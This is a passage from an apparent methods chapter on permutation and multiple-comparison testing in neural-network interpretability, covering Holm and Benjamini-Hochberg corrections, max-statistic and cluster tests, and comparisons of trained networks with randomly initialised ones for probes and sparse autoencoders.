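A test of the contrasts between families would have to shuffle whole families. Five families have only 120 possible orders, so even a perfect match between the ranking by ANC and the ranking by transfer would have a one-sided p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008.

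## Testing many layers and picking out the strongest

A suitable unit of shuffling makes a single test reliable, but a study of layers usually runs more than one. Suppose a network has 14 layers, there is no effect in any of them, and the 14 tests are independent. The chance that at least one p-value is 0.025 or lower is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%. Waagen and colleagues ran 210 tests for each kind of comparison, and about five of these would be expected to be significant even if every null hypothesis were true. Reporting only the most striking layer makes the problem worse, because readers cannot tell how many others were tested.

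### Correcting a list of p-values

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below a level α by comparing each of m p-values with α/m. Sture Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1) and so on, and rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

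Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The table shows both procedures applied to invented p-values from six layers, with α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
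|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the six layers are significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm leaves two, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the layer with the third-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own threshold, because the fourth-smallest is below its threshold.

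Holm's thresholds can rise along the list while keeping the chance of any false rejection at or below α. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, at most m − m₀ false ones can come before the first true one, so the threshold for that first true one is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α, however the tests depend on one another. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For six tests the divisor is 2.45, and none of the six layers would be significant.

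Controlling the false discovery rate also gives little assurance about any single layer. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated 20 groups of measurements, 15 with no effect and five with a real one. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the chance of at least one false positive among the 15 grew with the size of the five real effects. Real effects take the lowest p-value ranks, which leaves looser thresholds for everything else. A corrected list of ten layers therefore supports the claim that most of them changed, but not that layer 7 in particular did.

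The analyst also has to decide which tests to correct together. Rahimi and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg across the layers of a language model. Yang and colleagues applied it across 416 brain regions, separately for each pair of layers. A model with 12 layers has 66 pairs. Even if no layers differed, each pair would have up to a 5% chance of showing a significant region, so about three pairs might show one. Correcting within each pair suits a reader who wants to know which regions distinguish two given layers, but it doesn't account for scanning all 66 pairs for the most interesting one.

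Correcting for many tests requires more shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value must be no higher than the strictest threshold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested whether removing one direction from a layer's activations harms a model more than removing random directions does. It used 500 random directions, so its p-values could not be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value from its eight main tests by eight, which gives 0.016, and all the corrected values were at most 0.02. With more than 25 tests, 500 draws could not have produced a significant result at the 0.05 level. For 210 tests at the 0.025 level, Holm's procedure needs at least 8,399 shuffles, so the 50,000 that Waagen and colleagues used would be enough.

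### The largest value in each shuffle

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so 14 layers offer chance fewer than 14 separate opportunities, and these corrections are stricter than necessary. The max-statistic test, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young set out in a 1993 book, takes the dependence from the data:

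1. Compute the statistic at every layer from the data as they stand.
2. Shuffle the data once, and recompute the statistic at every layer from that one shuffle.
3. Record only the largest of the recomputed values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each layer, count the recorded maxima that are at least as large as the layer's own observed value. If there are b of them, the corrected p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

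Step 2 has to use the same shuffle at every layer. Suppose class separation in four batches of images rises by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 at one transition between layers, and by 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04 at the next. Both sums are 0.10. A paired test flips each batch's sign at both transitions together, which gives 16 patterns. Only the original pattern has a sum of 0.10 at either transition, so the corrected p-value for both is 1/16, or 0.0625, the same as for a single test.

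If the analyst flipped the signs separately at the two steps, there would be 256 combinations. At least one sum is 0.10 in 31 of them, so the p-value would be 0.12. Separate flips treat the two steps as unrelated, although every batch that rises at one also rises at the other. The proof that the test is valid requires each rearranged dataset to be as probable as the original. If the steps move together in the real data, a dataset in which they move independently doesn't meet that requirement.

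Testing a second step sometimes raises the p-value. If the third batch had fallen by 0.01 at the second step, flipping that batch alone would bring the second step's sum to 0.10, and the first step's corrected p-value would be 2/16. An extra layer increases the correction only when it produces a large value under a flip that did not already produce one.

The statistics should vary by chance about equally at every layer. Otherwise the noisiest layer produces nearly all the maxima, and real changes elsewhere go undetected. Dividing each layer's statistic by its standard error usually solves this. The test is strict, but it supports claims about individual layers. In Rousselet's simulations, its family-wise error rate stayed roughly constant regardless of the size of real effects elsewhere.

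Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used the max-statistic test to search the language model Mistral-7B for attention heads that represent two demographic groups as similar when their members give similar survey answers. Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' survey answers with the distances between their representations. The 169 groups fell into six types, such as race combined with religion (for example, Asian Hindus), and Robbani searched all 1,024 heads for each type.

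Robbani then shuffled the group labels and kept the best head from each shuffle. The threshold that the best correlation exceeded in 5% of shuffles ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type. With 1,024 heads to choose from, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.4, which would look impressive for a single head chosen in advance. Without shuffling, the best correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and were significant for all six types.

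The test corrects the p-value, but the selected correlation is still inflated. For race combined with religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45 and a corrected p-value of 0.0155. When Robbani selected the head on one part of the data and measured it on another, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32. For this type, the selected head also varied almost at random depending on which half of the groups was used to select it. These results are good evidence that some head reflects the survey answers, but much weaker evidence of which one.

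### Repeating the selection inside each shuffle

The max-statistic test works because it repeats the analyst's search for the strongest layer in every shuffle. Any other step that uses the labels must also be repeated in every shuffle.

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions in 75 social roles. The roles belonged to five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to international figures such as the president of the World Bank. At a middle layer, they averaged the representations of the roles in the top two levels and subtracted the average for the bottom two. This difference defines an axis, and in Qwen3-8B the roles' positions along it had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels.

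Qin and colleagues first tested this correlation by keeping the positions fixed and shuffling the levels among the roles. None of 20,000 shuffles matched the real correlation, so the p-value was 1/20,001. When they rebuilt the axis from the shuffled levels each time, the p-value rose to 0.131 in Qwen and 0.071 in Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is significant at 0.05.

The two tests differ so much because a layer has thousands of neurons and there are only 75 roles. With so many more neurons than roles, the difference between two groups' averages gives an axis that separates almost any two groups of roles, including random ones. A high correlation with the levels that defined the axis is therefore unsurprising. The test with fixed positions did not account for this because it used the axis defined by the real levels for the shuffled levels too.

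Other results in the paper are better evidence that the models represent social scale. The axis is nearly the same as the direction along which the roles vary most, which Qin and colleagues computed without using the levels. This alignment remained significant when they rebuilt the axis in every shuffle, with p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0007. In another experiment, they built axes from seven subject areas, such as healthcare and housing, and used them to order the levels in an eighth. The average rank correlation was between 0.89 and 1.00 across models and positions in the text. Because the eighth area played no part in building the axes, this test avoids the problem without any rebuilding.

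An analyst who chooses a probe's settings at each layer by its accuracy has to either repeat that choice after every shuffle or measure the final accuracy on inputs set aside beforehand. Repeating the choice takes more computing time and leaves fewer significant results, but the results it removes were not reliable.

### Runs of adjacent layers

A real change often extends over several neighbouring layers without being large at any one of them. The max-statistic test can miss such a change because it uses each layer's value separately. A cluster-based permutation test instead adds up neighbouring values. Eric Maris and Robert Oostenveld described a widely used version for brain recordings in 2007, with moments in time instead of layers.

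Suppose an analyst chooses a cut-off of 2.0, then tests ten layers and divides each change by its standard error. The results are 2.2, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.1 at layers 3 to 6, and below 1 at all the others. Layers 3 to 6 therefore form one run, or cluster, with a sum of 9.2. The analyst then shuffles the data many times, applies the same cut-off, and records the largest sum of any run in each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles have a largest sum of at least 9.2, the run has a p-value of 0.01. None of its four layers would be significant in a one-sided max-statistic test at the 5% level, where the threshold for ten independent layers is about 2.6.

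Using one shuffle for all layers matters even more here. Runs also occur by chance, because a random fluctuation at one layer usually continues into the next. Shuffling each layer separately would break up these runs, so ordinary fluctuations in the real data would look exceptional.

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied a cluster test to the 32 layers of a language model trained further on Greek. Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so a clause can put either the subject or the verb first without changing its meaning. For each of 128 sentences and each layer, the researchers summarized the activations after the start of a relative clause by their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They then tested whether a probe could use these four numbers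 to distinguish the two word orders.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random verb-first clause and a random subject-first clause in the right order, which is 0.5 at chance. They used a cluster test to find runs of layers where the AUC differed from 0.5 in either direction, with 1,000 permutations and a significance level of 0.01. Probes performed above chance from the early layers onwards, did best in the middle layers and declined towards chance in the final layers.

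The researchers then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUC was significantly below 0.5 over a run of early layers. A simple loss of information would have given an AUC near 0.5, so the late layers seem to reverse the early layers' code for word order.

The paper emphasises that this probe classified 99.3% of the verb-first clauses in those early layers as subject-first. This is weaker evidence than the AUC, because the probe also classified 98.0% of the subject-first clauses as subject-first. A shift in the four numbers between early and late layers could by itself make the probe give nearly every clause the same label. Such a shift would not affect the AUC, so the case for a reversal depends on the AUC.

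The paper does not specify which values have their signs flipped in the cluster test. If they are results from the ten cross-validation rounds, the p-values are probably too small, because any two rounds share eight-ninths of their training sentences and so their results are not independent. The same pattern appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two related models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the extent of the runs varied between models.

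### Where a change begins

A significant run of layers does not establish that a change begins at the run's first layer, as Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) explain in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data…*. The test gives one p-value for the whole run and none for its individual layers.

The null hypothesis of a cluster test is that the conditions are exchangeable at every layer at once. If they differ only at layers 10 to 15, that hypothesis is false, and rejecting it is correct even if the cluster covers layers 8 to 16. As Popov (2022) wrote in *Cluster-based permutation tests on pre-defined time windows*, a reply on a mailing list for analysts of brain recordings, "You confirm a significant effect, not a significant cluster." Rousselet found that false positives from the cluster test were more common right next to a real effect, because a chance fluctuation there joins the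 cluster. That simulation used noise that was independent from one moment to the next, and the cluster could extend further with correlated noise, which is more realistic for layers.

To measure the error, Rousselet simulated brain recordings with an effect that began at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250. Each simulated experiment compared 50 recordings with the effect and 50 without it. For the first three methods in the table, the estimated start is the first significant moment. The fourth, change-point detection, searches for the moments when the curve's mean and variance change. The bias is the median estimate minus the true start.

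| Method | Bias (ms) | Mean absolute error (ms) | Estimates before the true start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster test | 34 | 34.0 | 0.3% |
| Max-statistic test | 44 | 45.8 | 1.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% |
| Change-point detection | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% |

All four methods typically detected the effect late, because it starts small and becomes detectable only once it has grown. In an earlier simulation by Sassenhagen and Draschkow, the cluster test placed the start of the effect too early in more than 20% of runs, far more often than in Rousselet's. They used noise from a real recording, whereas Rousselet used artificial noise, simulated a single electrode and discarded any run that included time zero. These choices may explain the difference.

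The delays in milliseconds can't be converted into a number of layers, but the reason for them also applies to layers. If a statistic rises slightly at layer 5 and a little more at each later layer, it may first become significant at layer 8, or at layer 6 with more images. In the CIFAR10 networks of Waagen and colleagues, the rise over the first five layers was significant only in total, so an analyst who looked for the first significant layer would have placed the start of class separation too late.

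This bias remains even when several networks agree. When Rousselet took the median estimate over 20 simulated participants, the variance of the cluster test's estimates fell from 166 to 14, but the bias was still 34 milliseconds. Five networks that all first show a significant change at layer 8 could therefore all have started to change at layer 6.

Rousselet describes the start of an effect as a sustained absence followed by a sustained presence. Testing each layer separately cannot establish this, because a non-significant result at layer 7 is not evidence of absence, and a significant result at layer 8 does not show that the two layers differ. To test whether they differ, an analyst can subtract the rise at layer 7 from the rise at layer 8 within each batch of images and randomly flip the signs of the differences. If the analyst chose layer 8 after looking at the curve, they have to repeat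 the search over all layers in each round of sign flips. To estimate the starting layer, an analyst can find it again in many random resamples of the networks and images and report the range.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues describe a reversal "around layer 22". Their cluster test could not have located it there, because it tested the late probe only on layers 0 to 19. They based the layer number on the signs of the coefficients of separate probes at each layer. Each probe has only four coefficients, and the probes' performance declines towards chance in the last layers, so some of the signs there may be accidental. The evidence that early and late layers differ is much stronger than the evidence for a boundary at layer 22.

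### The best match between two networks

Searching for the strongest result also affects comparisons between networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if one model processes images and the other text. Their evidence included similarity scores that rose with the language model's capability. Each score was the highest among all pairs of layers from the two models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues show that increasing either width or depth can raise such scores by chance.

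The effect of width is clearest for linear CKA. Let X and Y be the tables of activations for the same n inputs in two layers, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the two layers are unrelated, one might expect XᵀY to be close to zero. Each of its entries is indeed small, but there are as many entries as pairs of neurons, and squaring prevents them from cancelling out. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level of CKA grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of neurons, as long as d is small compared with n.

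For two unrelated layers of d neurons with independent, normally distributed activations, dividing the expected values gives a chance level of about d/(n + d) for CKA measured on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower. Width also inflates CKA when the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple case that, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers become wider, whatever its true value.

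Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each representation and computes the share that appears in both lists. For unrelated representations of n inputs, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth affects the maximum score because deeper models have more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The largest of 144 independent normal values is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,024 is about 3.2. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that, whatever the correlations, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times √(log M).

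Their remedy is a max-statistic test with an added rescaling step. They shuffle the match between inputs, so that each image is paired with the caption of another. Every layer of the language model gets the same shuffle. They recompute the similarity of all pairs of layers and keep the highest value. Shuffling changes neither model's own representations, so the shuffled scores contain the same inflation from width and depth as the real one. If τ is the threshold that a score must exceed to be significant, the calibrated score is

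(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.50. The order of two comparisons can therefore reverse after calibration. In simulations with unrelated representations, calibrating each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth. The calibration has to include the search.

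Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
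| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement of the inputs. The result for neighbours is convincing, since calibration barely changes it and it also holds for lists of 20, 50 and 100 neighbours. The negative result is less certain, because the correlation is 0.45 rather than zero and how much of the trend remains depends on the version of CKA. The 204 combinations also contain only 12 language models from three families, which is too few to clearly distinguish a moderate trend from none.

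The measures differ in how their calibrated scores change with capability, but their p-values do not help to distinguish them. All 204 combinations were significant for both CKA and neighbour overlap, and most p-values were about 0.002, the minimum for 500 shuffles. The null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated, which is false for any two models that extract something from an image and its caption.

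For two layers of the same network, this null hypothesis is false because the later layer computes its output from the earlier one. Shuffling the inputs at one layer breaks this dependence, so with enough inputs the p-value will nearly always be as small as the number of shuffles allows. Rejecting the hypothesis does not show that the representation changed between the layers, since the result would be just as significant if the later layer were an exact copy of the earlier one.

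## Telling what training added from what was already there

Even in a network that has learned nothing, any two layers are related, and a layer's representations are often related to the labels. An analyst who shuffles the labels many times and never matches the real probe accuracy can conclude that the representations are related to the labels, but not that training produced the relationship. A network with random weights often passes the same test, because it preserves structure already in its input.

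### From "above chance" to "learned"

Suppose a probe predicts from layer 8 of a language model whether a film review is positive, and it is more accurate with the real labels than with any of 1,000 shuffled sets. The usual argument from this result to a claim about the network has four statements:

1. The probe is more accurate than it would almost ever be if the labels had nothing to do with the representations.
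2. The representations at layer 8 are therefore related to the labels.
3. Training therefore created this relation.
4. The network therefore uses the relation in its task.

The test justifies the claim that the representations and labels are related, but not that training created the relation. To justify that, one would need to find no such relation in an untrained copy of the network, and shuffling the labels does not involve an untrained copy.

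The claim that the network uses the relation also needs separate evidence. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on a task that required a linguistic property, such as verb tense, with models trained on one that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both.

A random layer can preserve a relation between its input and the classes. Let x be an input of n numbers, and suppose that the weighted sum w·x separates the classes. A layer with m neurons and random weights W outputs Wx. If m is at least n, the columns of W are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a list of probe weights u with Wᵀu = w. Then u·(Wx) = w·x, so a probe on the random layer can make exactly the same predictions as a probe on the input. Narrower layers lose some information. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU make the match inexact, but they can also help a probe, as they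 did in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier.

In some studies, the permutation test is so easy to pass that it is useless. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that take a position and a time as inputs and solve physics equations. The concepts it tests vary smoothly with position and time, but so do many functions that an untrained network computes. Shuffling a concept's values across positions and times destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed the test easily. The paper therefore compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

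In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) gives an example where training contributed almost nothing to a positive score. Parra trained 25 small language models, five on simple English stories and 20 on computer code, and used their activations to predict the brain activity of people reading English. On one set of brain scans, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.122 for the models trained on stories, 0.069 for those trained on code, and 0.064 for models with random weights. Training on code therefore added only 0.005. Without the random-weight models for comparison, the score of 0.069 might suggest that learning code makes a network more brain-like.

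Shuffled labels are still a common baseline for probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful if its accuracy is significantly higher than with shuffled labels and at least 5% higher on average. Finding out how much of that success is due to training would require running the same probes on a random network.

### Control tasks

Earlier work addressed a different worry, that the probe itself might have learned the task with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its random label.

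The shuffle therefore moves all occurrences of a word together. If each occurrence had its own random label, a probe could not predict the labels in new sentences, and the task would not measure memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
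|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe is 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Its control task accuracy on the second layer must therefore have been 65.2%, so individual words were harder to recognise there. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

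*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy on the control task is pure memorisation, because a word like "love" has only one label there, while in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that success on a random task may not be due to the probe alone.

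Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with restricted shuffles. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still did better with the real labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

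All these controls use the trained network throughout, so they cannot show what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang describe them as complementary to baselines with random representations.

### One trained network against 100 random ones

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found significant "brain activity" because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 position paper by Méloux and colleagues, revised in November 2026, uses the salmon as an analogy for false findings about neural networks.

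In the paper's demonstration with a random version of BERT, the correlations with sentiment resemble the salmon, but the probe's accuracy is a harder case because a random network can preserve information about which words a review contains. The activations may therefore really be related to sentiment, and the error is to treat this relation as something the network learned.

To avoid this error, Méloux and colleagues run the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. They count how many score at least as high as the trained network and calculate the p-value with the same formula as for random shuffles. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. They tested every layer for three properties:

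| Property | Trained model | Inputs | Weights randomised | Layers significantly better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 1,000 film-review sentences | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | All | Middle layers |
| Place coordinates | Pythia-160m | Place names | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. With a cut-off of 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched the trained one at each layer. Random networks could plausibly do this well because the probe used the average activation over all the words in a sentence, and individual words often reveal the sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so training may have added something there that the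 test was too weak to confirm.

For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Méloux and colleagues warn that the other layers may still contain the information. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word before the first block processes it. Even when the numbers are random, each word has its own fixed list, so a probe can learn that "the" is an article, much as it memorises labels in a control task. The test measures how much better a trained layer is than a random one, so a layer can contain a great deal of information about parts of speech and still fail if a random layer contains just as much.

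The test of place coordinates compared the trained network with networks that kept its trained embeddings but had randomised blocks after them. A probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude (R² of about 0.45). Random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

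Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain. To show this, the final layers would have to outperform the embeddings as well as the random networks, because a layer that copied the embeddings unchanged would have an R² of 0.45, already well above 0.38. The 25 standard deviations measure the advantage relative to the small differences between random networks, and the paper describes the improvement itself as slight.

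### Embeddings and later layers

The evidence that later layers add information about places is stronger for larger models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used 39,585 place names to compare trained layers with the same models' embeddings. The table shows R² for latitude and longitude on names not used to train the probes.

| Representation of a place name | Latitude | Longitude |
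|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a fixed list of numbers for each word | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average embedding | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected later layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected later layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

GloVe derives its numbers from which words appear together in text and does no further processing when given a name, so word associations alone can explain about half the variance in coordinates. The later layers of both language models add a great deal to this, and Barenholtz chose those layers without using the test data.

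Most of what Llama's activations add is information about which country a place is in. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less. The probe therefore shows that Llama can usually sort places by country, but not that it has a detailed map.

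This comparison measures what the later layers add to the embeddings. The embeddings are also a product of training, so measuring the full effect of training requires randomising them too.

### Which null for which question

Each way of constructing a null distribution keeps some things fixed and randomises others:

| Null | What stays fixed | Question | Permutation test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trained network and inputs | Are the representations related to the labels? | Yes |
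| All weights reinitialised | Architecture, inputs and labels | Is the trained layer better than the same layer with random weights? | No, but the p-value formula is the same |
| Blocks reinitialised, embeddings kept | The above and the trained embeddings | Are the trained blocks better than random processing of the same embeddings? | No, but the p-value formula is the same |
| Random rotation of the representations | Distances between inputs | Does the result depend on particular neurons? | Not strictly, but a similar proof applies |
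| Earlier checkpoints | Architecture and training run | When during training did the structure appear? | No, and the formula does not apply within one run |

Reinitialisation is a different kind of Monte Carlo test from a permutation test because it creates new networks instead of rearranging existing data. The formula still works because, under the null hypothesis, the trained network's score is one more draw from the distribution of random networks' scores. With only one trained network, a rejection applies to that network and may not hold for another training run.

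With several trained and several random networks, an analyst can shuffle the labels "trained" and "random" among them, which is a true permutation test. Parra did an exact test this way with five networks trained on stories and three random ones. All five scored higher than all three on two sets of brain data. There are 56 ways to choose three networks from eight, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/56, or 0.036. This is the smallest value possible with so few networks, and it is too large to remain significant after correction for the study's 12 main comparisons. With 20 random networks instead of three, the minimum would be 2/53,130. The extra networks would need no training, but with unequal groups it would be safer to divide the difference between the groups by its standard error.

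Random rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, but not claims based on the HP statistic or CKA, because neither rotating the layer nor renumbering its neurons changes those values. Rotations form a group, so the proof for permutation tests also applies to them if the null hypothesis is that no direction in the layer is special.

Checkpoints are copies of a network saved during training. Checkpoints from one run come in a fixed order and depend on one another, so they are not exchangeable. To test for a change between two checkpoints, one can save both in several independent runs and randomly flip the sign of each run's difference. Waagen and colleagues addressed a similar question by comparing each layer before and after training, but they shuffled pairs of classes within each network.

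Two runs of the same further training differ by chance, so comparing the resulting model with random weights or with the original model is not enough to show what the training added. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore repeated one kind of fine-tuning four times with different random seeds. The similarity between the original and fine-tuned models was 17 to 20 standard deviations below the typical similarity between two fine-tuned models. The paper warns against using a "borrowed null", the variation between runs of some other training method. Here the borrowed null would have given almost the same answer, but an analyst could not have known that without the extra runs.

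The choice of statistic can decide whether the trained or the untrained network looks better. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compared both kinds of network with activity in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. The better match depended on the combination of distance measure and scaling, of which the paper tried 36. With some combinations, the overall strength of the response to each image dominated the comparison. The trained network did better in two datasets under a prediction method fixed in advance.

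### Objections to testing against random networks

Méloux and colleagues disagree with researchers who expect better methods to solve the problem without more statistics. They point out that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. They accept others' aim of judging an explanation by whether it is useful, but note that a measure of usefulness can also give misleading results if nobody checks what a random network would score.

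Méloux and colleagues use a small example to answer a third group, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, or that we should accept the simplest explanation that fits. In the example, two internal units each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone explains the output perfectly, and the two explanations are equally simple. Only an intervention, such as forcing one unit to 1 when the input is 0, shows that both units matter. The example also shows a limit of random baselines, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all beat them.

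Random networks take little compute to produce because they need no training, and 20 of them are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. Testing many layers requires more networks. With Holm's correction over BERT's 12 layers, the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0042, which even 100 random networks cannot produce. A max-statistic test, which uses the best layer of each random network, would avoid this problem. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

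### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

Similar comparisons have cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. To check this, they often have a language model describe a feature from examples and measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

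Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. Scores were close to chance in a control where each occurrence of a word had a new random embedding. The scores therefore depended on words having consistent embeddings but, in the largest model, hardly on training.

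The algebra is similar to that for probes. If the input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then a random layer outputs Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few features with the same z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

A different statistic did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models most features continued to respond to one word or a few. A feature that responds to only one word scores high because it is easy to describe, but a network can produce such a feature without having learned anything. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score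 is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks, not that they find nothing more.

How one randomises the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues used both the models' starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The new weights gave results closer to the trained models' than the starting weights did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. A trained model's advantage over its starting weights may therefore partly reflect a change in scale.

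*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used a permutation test to find the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, repeating the search after each of 200 shuffles of the group labels. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 with the shuffled ones. This is very strong evidence that some feature distinguishes the groups. But if the groups use different words, a feature from a random network might distinguish them too.

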